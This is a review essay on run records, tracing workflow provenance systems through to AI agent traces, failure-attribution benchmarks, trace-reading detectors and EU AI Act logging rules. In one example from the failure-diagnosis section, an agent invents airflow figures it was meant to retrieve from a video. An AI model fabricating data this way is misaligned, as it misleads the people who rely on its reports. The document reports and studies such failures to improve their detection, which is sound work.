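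Notebooks such as Jupyter made it easier to work without a workflow system. A notebook combines code, text and results in one document, and a scientist can run any piece of the code at any time. This suits exploratory analysis, but the notebook normally keeps only the latest output of each piece and has no lineage graph. If the scientist runs the fifth piece, then edits the second and saves the notebook, the fifth piece's result may not match the code above it.

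Scientists left particular workflow systems but kept describing analyses as connected steps. Nextflow and Snakemake users write workflows as text files, which they can edit and keep under version control like any other program, and Galaxy still offers a graphical interface.

### Workflows that stopped working

Many shared Taverna workflows no longer ran, which gave users another reason to lose interest. In *Why workflows break*, Zhao, Gomez-perez and colleagues (2012) tested a collection of Taverna workflows from myExperiment. As many as 80% either failed to run or did not produce the same results. The main cause was that other people had changed or shut down the databases and web services the workflows depended on. Other workflows lacked example data or needed unavailable software. The sample came from one system that relied heavily on outside services, so the rate does not apply to workflows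 in general, but Zhao and colleagues expected similar problems in other systems that depended on such services.

A run record does not prevent this. *Cloud Infrastructure Provenance Collection and Management to Reproduce Scientific Workflow Execution* (2018) points out that such a record describes how a program produced the data but does not contain copies of the workflow, the services and the data. Taverna did not manage the software its workflows called, so two runs of the same workflow could use different versions of a program. Zhao and colleagues recommended storing a minimum set of supporting material with each workflow, and built a tool that checked whether the set was complete.

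Workflows also decay in Galaxy, which is still in active use. *Reusability Challenges of Scientific Workflows* examined a sample of Galaxy workflows in 2023 and found that 12.38% contained at least one deprecated tool, 39.09% needed updated tools before they could be reused, and 3.91% did not load. An outdated tool is usually easier to replace than a web service that no longer exists, so this problem is milder than the one in Taverna.

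In principle, lineage becomes more valuable as workflows decay, because the record of a workflow that no longer runs may be the only remaining evidence of how a result came about. According to Kepler's archived design notes, one intended use was to let a scientist inspect key intermediate results and decide whether to trust an outcome, without running anything. Ooms points out that cached output can also keep a workflow running when a web service is temporarily unreachable.

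But these benefits depend on somebody keeping the intermediate data. The early VisTrails log did not keep it, and Taverna kept it only until the user closed the program. The builders wanted provenance mainly so that others could repeat their work. For most of the workflows that Zhao and colleagues tested, a perfect lineage graph would have helped a reader understand the original run but would not have restored the missing services.

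### Records kept for an audit

Supporters of provenance can argue that a rarely used record still has value, just as few people read a building's fire-safety certificates until there is a fire. *Provenance in Kepler-based Scientific Workflow Systems*, by Altintas, Chin and colleagues, mentions that people sometimes wanted historical information about workflows for legal reasons. Ernie paid for a provenance system largely to account for its own work.

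Simple arithmetic can support this argument. At the 1.11 seconds estimated earlier for recording one brain-atlas run, recording a thousand runs would take 18.5 minutes of computer time. If the records saved somebody a day of resolving a dispute about just one of those runs, they would save time overall, even with the 2.5 hours of annotation assumed earlier. This assumes, though, that the laboratory has kept the right record and that it contains the information needed to resolve the dispute.

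Frew and colleagues designed ES3 for records that people seldom read and eventually discard. When a scientist asks to publish a data set, a program traces the data set's lineage backwards and tests every file and program used to produce it. It might check whether the code is in a version-control repository, whether the record includes the software version, or whether a downloaded file still had its original checksum when the scientist used it. The checksum test would reveal that somebody had analysed the wrong file under the right name. The program then lists the failures and corrects those it can, for instance by adding missing code to the repository.

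Under this arrangement, software reads the record, so the scientist does not have to learn a query language, and the checks run when the scientist has a reason to care about the answer. The checks do not apply to exploratory work, where using test data or unfinished code is acceptable. Frew and colleagues had only begun to build the publishing system when they described it, so their description shows how an audit could work but not whether scientists would have accepted one.

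The argument from audits is weakest when nobody tests the records until they are needed. A user of smart reruns notices if the cache is empty, and Carl would have noticed if a trace had stopped halfway to the error. A record that goes unread for five years can be missing the same information without anyone knowing. Ernie discovered the gaps only because the organisation wrote reports from its records. An archive could find such gaps earlier by trying each month to trace a few old results back to their original inputs, while the people who produced the results could still supply what was missing.

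## What carries over to records of AI agents' work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, calling tools such as web search, and sometimes other agents. Its run record, or agent trace, contains the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. People ask the same questions about agents as they did about workflows, such as which input led to a result and which step went wrong. Recording runs and writing queries have both become easier. But lineage through a language model is even coarser than lineage through a Taverna service, and the records of two agents are no easier to join than those of two workflow systems in 2007. The biggest change is that software can now read a trace and suggest which step was at fault, though its suggestions are often wrong.

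### Model calls as black-box steps

For each call, an agent sends the model a block of text called the context, which may include instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results. Any part of the context may affect the output. A recorder can save the context and the output, but not which parts of the context affected the output, so a model call is a black-box step with coarse lineage.

Suppose an agent makes three calls, each with 200 items in its context. Each call produces ten statements, and all ten go into the context of the next call:

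| Call | New items in the context | Statements from the previous call | Original items in the lineage of each new statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Second | 190 | 10 | 390 |
| Third | 190 | 10 | 580 |

After three calls, every final statement has all 580 original items in its lineage. If each statement depended on only two items in its context, a final statement would depend on at most eight original items (2 × 2 × 2), and at least 572 would be irrelevant. A forward search has the same problem, since an error in one item of the first context would cast doubt on all 30 statements.

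Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real traces in *CatchBench*, a set of tests for software that audits agents. When they treated each step as depending on the full context before it, ranking the steps by their dependencies gave the same order as ranking them by position, so the lineage graph added no information to the ranking.

Taverna's repetition over a list is the old remedy that carries over best. An agent that has to summarise 200 documents can make 200 calls, and the record then links each summary to one document. This doesn't work if the task is to compare the documents. The one-to-one annotations that Missier and colleagues proposed are less useful, because a designer can't know in advance which items a model will use in a call. An agent could ask the model to list the items it used for each statement, but that list would be another model output. If it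 were wrong, the record would look precise but point to the wrong sources.

Other remedies relied on the workflow description, which developers used to narrow searches and mark the important steps. An agent often chooses its next step while it runs, so there may be no such description.

One problem Alper identified is smaller for agents. The astronomer looking for M31 had to open separate data files, but an agent trace usually contains the text the model received, so a simple search for "M31" can find it.

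### What PROV-AGENT records

Renan Souza, who had led the work on the ProvLake recorder, later adapted workflow provenance to agents. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, point out that some agent software already records prompts and responses but keeps them apart from the rest of the workflow. Nobody can then follow a model's decision to the simulation it affected. PROV-AGENT extends the W3C's PROV standard so that one graph can hold both:

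| Part of the record | Kind of thing in PROV | Example from a 3D-printing workflow |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | agent | the agent that analyses each printed layer |
| Tool execution | activity | choosing the control setting for layer 2 |
| Model call | activity | the request to GPT-4o about that choice |
| Prompt and response | entities | the text sent and the text received |
| Ordinary task | activity | the physics simulation for layer 2 |
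| Data | entities | sensor readings, scores and the final decision |

The recording software is an open-source system called Flowcept. A developer adds one line of code, a "decorator", above the function that defines a tool, and places a wrapper around the language model. Whenever the tool runs, the decorator saves its inputs and outputs. The wrapper saves the prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. Flowcept then links the tool execution to the model calls that informed it. This is much less work than the ProvLake method, and it works because nearly everything an agent does passes through a few standard interfaces. However, the first version recorded only a name and identifier for the agent itself, so a user could not tell from the record whether the agent's tools had changed between two runs.

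Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a workflow that Oak Ridge National Laboratory was developing for a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer as the machine prints it. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the effects of possible settings for the next layers, another program scores the predictions, and an agent uses GPT-4o to choose a setting. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was not ready, so the team used an imitation of the workflow.

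One of their five example queries retrieved the prompt and response behind a surprising decision about layer 2. It followed only a few links and returned text that a person could read and judge. Another was meant to trace erroneous data to its source. That is much harder to do from the graph, because each decision is an input to the next. The lineage of the decision for layer 1,000 would include the sensor readings for all 1,000 layers, and any of them could be the source of the error.

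The demonstration showed that the graph can represent an agent's work. Souza and colleagues did not measure how much recording slowed the workflow, how large the records became or how often the answers were right.

### The cost of recording and of reading

Recording probably slows an agent very little, because model calls are slow. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) reports that models took about two seconds to respond in a test of a system for answering questions about run records. At Karma's old overhead of 74 milliseconds per step, recording would add 3.7% to a two-second call if the agent waited for the recorder. Flowcept avoids most of the wait by holding records in memory and sending them in batches. The 3.7% is an estimate from old measurements, so agents still need to be timed with and without recording.

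Storage needs more care, because agents typically resend the whole history of a task to the model at each call. A recorder that saves every prompt in full therefore saves the same text many times. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls and its history grows by 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. The last prompt has 200,000 tokens, but the 100 prompts together have 10.1 million, about 50 times as many. A recorder can avoid this by storing each piece of text once and listing which pieces each prompt contained, much as VisTrails stored edits instead of whole workflows.

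A system that records an AI agent's work cannot save space by discarding the model's outputs and regenerating them later, as early VisTrails did with intermediate images, because rerunning the model may produce a different output. Souza and colleagues ran each of their test questions three times because models could give slightly different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Agent traces do not necessarily have many steps. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one widely used set of 126 failed runs has 1,099 steps, or about nine per run, and another set of 218 has 5,898, or 27 per run. The brain-atlas workflow had 15. But agents' steps can contain a lot of text. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) gave whole traces of programming tasks to three recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,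 and between 23% and 29% of the traces were too long for the model to accept. Most of the work is therefore now in reading the record rather than writing it.

### Two names for one document

The naming problem from the second Provenance Challenge, where PASS could not match MINDSWAP's "AtlasHeader" with its own atlas.hdr, is just as serious for agents. Suppose that two companies' agents read the same safety report. Agent A downloads the PDF from the publisher, and Agent B receives a copy by email. Each recorder assigns its own identifier:

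| | Agent A's record | Agent B's record | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | doc-17 | file-9c2e | no |
| Hash of the PDF | 5d41… | 5d41… | yes |
| Hash of the text given to the model | a80b… | 77f2… | no |

Suppose two agents read the same document but record it under different identifiers. Each sends a summary to a third agent, which concludes that two sources agree. If someone joins the records by identifier, the graph contains two unrelated documents, and the conclusion seems to have independent support.

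A hash of the original PDF would reveal the duplicate if both recorders computed one. But an agent usually gives the model text extracted from the file. If the two agents use different extraction programs, or one shortens the report to fit the context, the texts and their hashes will differ. Recorders that save only what the model received would then miss the duplicate.

The example record that Souza and colleagues published from a chemistry workflow has the same weakness. The task identifier begins with the task's start time, the workflow identifier is a random string, and one chemical bond is named "C-H_3". Another laboratory's software could number the bonds differently. The record also gives each molecular fragment's structure in a standard chemical notation, which another laboratory could recognise if its software wrote the structure in the same way.

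A language model could probably have guessed that "AtlasHeader" and atlas.hdr were the same file, so files recorded under different names no longer have to be matched by hand. But a store with 10,000 documents has about 50 million pairs to compare, and a wrong guess would create a false match. It is safer to record a document's web address and the hash of the original file when the agent first obtains the document.

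### Asking in plain language

Scientists used to have to know both a query language and the recorder's names for everything before they could query a run record. In a system built by Souza and colleagues, a user types a question and a language model writes short Python code to search a table of recent steps. The model receives only a summary of the record, which lists the kinds of steps in the workflow, the names of their inputs and outputs, and a few example values. The prompt therefore stays about the same length whether the workflow has run once or a thousand times.

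They tested the system with 20 questions about a small artificial workflow, for which people had written correct queries. Two language models then compared the generated code with the correct code and scored it from 0 to 1:

| Model that wrote the query | Score from GPT | Score from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Smaller models did worse, and the smallest often invented fields. Even GPT-4 scored only 0.06 when given just a general description of its job and the table. Adding sample questions with their queries and the summary of the workflow raised this to 0.56. It scored 0.92 with sample questions and written guidelines, such as which field to use for a range of times, and 0.97 with everything together.

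The Kepler team in the third Provenance Challenge had to know that the right input had the role "FileEntry". Someone still has to supply this kind of knowledge, but can now write it once as a guideline instead of putting it into every query. The scores are somewhat inflated, because the team that developed the guidelines kept testing and improving them on the same kinds of questions until the results were satisfactory.

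In a more realistic trial, a chemist asked ten questions while a workflow was calculating the energy needed to break each bond in ethanol. Eight of the answers were right or partly right. The system correctly identified the strongest bond, but when the chemist asked how many atoms the parent molecule had, it answered 81 instead of nine. The generated code had added up the atoms of every molecule in the table. Ethanol has nine atoms and eight bonds, and the fragments from breaking any one bond also have nine atoms in total, so the sum was 9 + 8 × 9 = 81. A chemist would notice this mistake at once, but could easily miss a similar one about an unfamiliar molecule. The interface also displays the code, so users who can read Python can check it.

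None of these tests involved following lineage through many steps. Souza and colleagues wrote that such searches would need "significant additional work", partly because a table represents a graph poorly. The tests therefore do not show how well the system would answer the first question of the first Provenance Challenge, which was to find everything that led to the Atlas X Graphic. An easier query language also cannot recover information that the recorder did not save.

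### Finding the step that went wrong

When an agent fails, its developer usually wants to know which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced *Who&When*, the standard test of whether software can identify that step. The test consists of failed runs by groups of agents working together, 126 by automatically designed groups and 58 by hand-built ones. People marked the decisive error in each run.

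Scores have risen considerably since 2025. The best result on the automatic part comes from Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The best on the hand-built part comes from *ReCast* (2026), a method that learns how to represent steps so that the faulty one stands out. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, also calculated how well a fixed rule would do without reading the trace at all:

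| Method | Correct step, automatic part | Correct step, hand-built part |
|---|---|---|
| Best original results, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Best fixed rule | 16% (always the first step) | 12% (always the last step) |
| *ReCast*, October 2026 | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Influence graphs with Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

On the hand-built part, the best original method did worse than always blaming the last step. Current methods are clearly better than guessing but still miss nearly half of the errors in one part and two-thirds in the other. Newer models alone do not solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 whole traces from the automatic part, the models found the right step in 45% to 50% of the runs.

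Bakish and colleagues provide good evidence that lineage can help a reader. They kept the model the same and changed how they presented the trace. With the raw log, Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 58 of 125 runs. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised the count to 61. Adding links that showed which later steps had reused earlier work, and what had gone wrong as a result, raised the count to 65. In the full method, one agent builds a graph suited to the trace, and another follows its links backwards and checks them against the log. This method found the right step in 69 runs.

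Those links differ from the ones a workflow engine records because a language model adds them after the run, and only where a later step seems to have inherited something relevant to the failure. This keeps the graph sparse, unlike coarse lineage. But the links are the model's interpretation, so a reader has to check them, whereas nobody had to check a workflow engine's record that softmean had read a file.

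Bakish and colleagues also report that their method came within three steps of the error in 84% of runs. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the average run has about nine steps, and a guess at the middle one would be within three steps of most of the others.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, found that a model's internal activity often contains enough information to identify the faulty step even when the model names a different one. Better ways of extracting that information could raise the scores further.

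Results on planted errors can be misleading. Duan and colleagues trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and character sequences in them. It found 90.9% of the errors that researchers planted in one set of traces, but only 27.1% of the natural errors in another. The traces with natural errors were also much longer, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer whose agent failed without a planted error should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

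Some failures have no single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with simulated customer-service agents that change a database. Their software replays a failed run and checks after each change whether the correct actions could still produce the right final database. The decisive step is the first change after which they could not. Only 66 (11%) of one model's 596 failures had such a step. In most of the rest, the agent had stopped before finishing, and the benchmark marked the point where it stopped. A rule that always picks the last step could therefore score as high as 96% on some sets of runs without revealing anything about the failure.

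Replay tests causation, which the lineage graphs of the Provenance Challenge could not do. It checks whether the outcome could still have been avoided, which is the kind of question Halpern asks. But it requires a known correct result and a copy of the environment that software can reset, so it works better for a test database than for an email that an agent has already sent.

*TRAIL* (2025) is a benchmark that asks for all the errors in a trace. It has 148 traces, some from agents that answer research questions (GAIA) and some from agents that fix software (SWE-bench). People marked 841 errors in them, and Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of the traces they examined had more than one. Madvil and colleagues, who work for Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation software, report these results:

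| Method | GAIA traces | SWE-bench traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reading the whole trace, 2025 | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 reading the whole trace, 2026 | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 in the Deepchecks system, 2026 | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The percentages are the share of reported errors that match a marked error in both place and type. They do not count missed errors, so a program that reported only the obvious ones could score well. A second measure, which penalises missed types of error, also improved over GPT-5.4 alone, from 0.43 to 0.55 on the GAIA traces and from 0.50 to 0.70 on the others.

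GPT-5.4 did much better in the Deepchecks system because it did not have to read everything at once. The system evaluates each model call and tool call separately, then examines the whole run for problems such as repeated searches. In one trace, an agent had invented airflow figures that it was supposed to get from a YouTube video. Both the separate checks and the overall check found the invented figures. Only the separate checks found a badly formatted tool call, and only the overall check found that the agent had retrieved nothing relevant and kept repeating itself. The method is expensive because the system makes several judgements about every step.

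### Who reads agent traces

Engineers appear to be the main human readers of these records. Bakish and colleagues write that engineers still do most of the diagnosis of failed runs but rarely read raw logs from beginning to end. They use tools such as LangSmith and Phoenix, which arrange a trace as a tree that they can filter and expand. Researchers also read traces. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes studies that classified failures in 120, more than 1,600 and 10,000 runs.

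These works show what people read traces for, but not how often, so it is unclear whether most agent traces are also "write once read never". Debugging is plainly one use, as it was for workflows, and it benefits the engineer who reads the trace. If an agent's decision harms someone outside the company, that person has a reason to want the trace read but usually has no access to it.

Automated reading helps because software can go through every trace without needing a personal incentive, unlike the participants at MITRE. But somebody has to pay for it and act on the results, and false alarms can make that expensive. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. It takes about a millisecond per run. They set it to flag 10% of successful runs by mistake, which has the following consequences for 1,000 runs:

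| Share of runs that fail | Failures | False alarms | Failures found (approximate) | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 32 | 25% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 6 | 6% |

Naagarajan and Streif conclude that people should use such a detector to choose which runs to review first, not to replace the review. In the 5% case, a reviewer would read about 127 traces instead of 1,000 and find roughly two-thirds of the failures. Asking a language model whether a run had succeeded did not work as an alternative in their tests, because the model labeled 99% of the runs failures.

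They also warn that a company could use a cheap detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them. They propose keeping the detector's alarms in the record, so that an auditor can see if someone removes one.

### Logging duties in the European Union

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act will require systems that the law classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. These rules apply to an AI agent only if it is, or is part of, a high-risk system, so many coding and research agents will fall outside them.

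The rules are not yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I.

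Article 12 does not explicitly require anyone to read the logs, and neither does the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out the duties of organisations that use these systems. These organisations must keep the logs for at least six months, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor its operation according to the provider's instructions. Those instructions could call for regular log reviews, and an organisation that suspects a risk would probably look at the logs. But an organisation could monitor the system by checking its outputs and any complaints, and leave the logs unopened until they expired.

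Article 12 does not mention lineage either. A list of timestamped events could satisfy much of the article without showing which document led to which decision. Chapman and Rosenthal's experience with mandates suggests that some organisations will record the minimum, unless the duty to monitor gives somebody a reason to use the logs.

### Design choices that the evidence favours

Developers can record agents cheaply, so their main decisions are about making the records useful to a reader:

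- Save prompts, responses and tool results in full when they occur, but store repeated text only once. Models may answer differently the next time, so software cannot reliably recreate a missing response.
- Process items in separate calls where the task allows. With 200 documents in one context, the record can't show which one mattered. Separate calls cost more if each has to repeat long instructions, so this makes most sense where somebody is likely to need the source of each result.
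- Give every outside document a lasting identity when it arrives, consisting of its address and a hash of the original file, and pass both on to other agents. As the PASS team found, shared names are hard to add afterwards.
- Provide a tested function for following lineage, like the "ancestors" function in MTCProv, and let the language model call it. Models wrote good queries for tables, but Souza and colleagues did not test them on long searches. The answer should also list the records it used, so that a user can catch mistakes such as the 81 atoms.
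- Let automated readers examine a trace in parts or follow links through it. GPT-5.4 matched over four times as many of its reported errors on GAIA traces when it judged steps separately, and Claude Opus 5 found 11 more faulty steps with a graph than with a raw log.
- Use automated findings to choose which runs people read, and include some runs that raised no alarm. At a failure rate of 5%, the detector that Naagarajan and Streif tested would miss about 18 of every 50 failures, and a reviewer who read only flagged runs would never find out.
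- Make the record part of something the operator already needs, as result caching did for workflows. An agent that can resume an interrupted task from its saved steps would give the operator an immediate reason to keep the trace complete.
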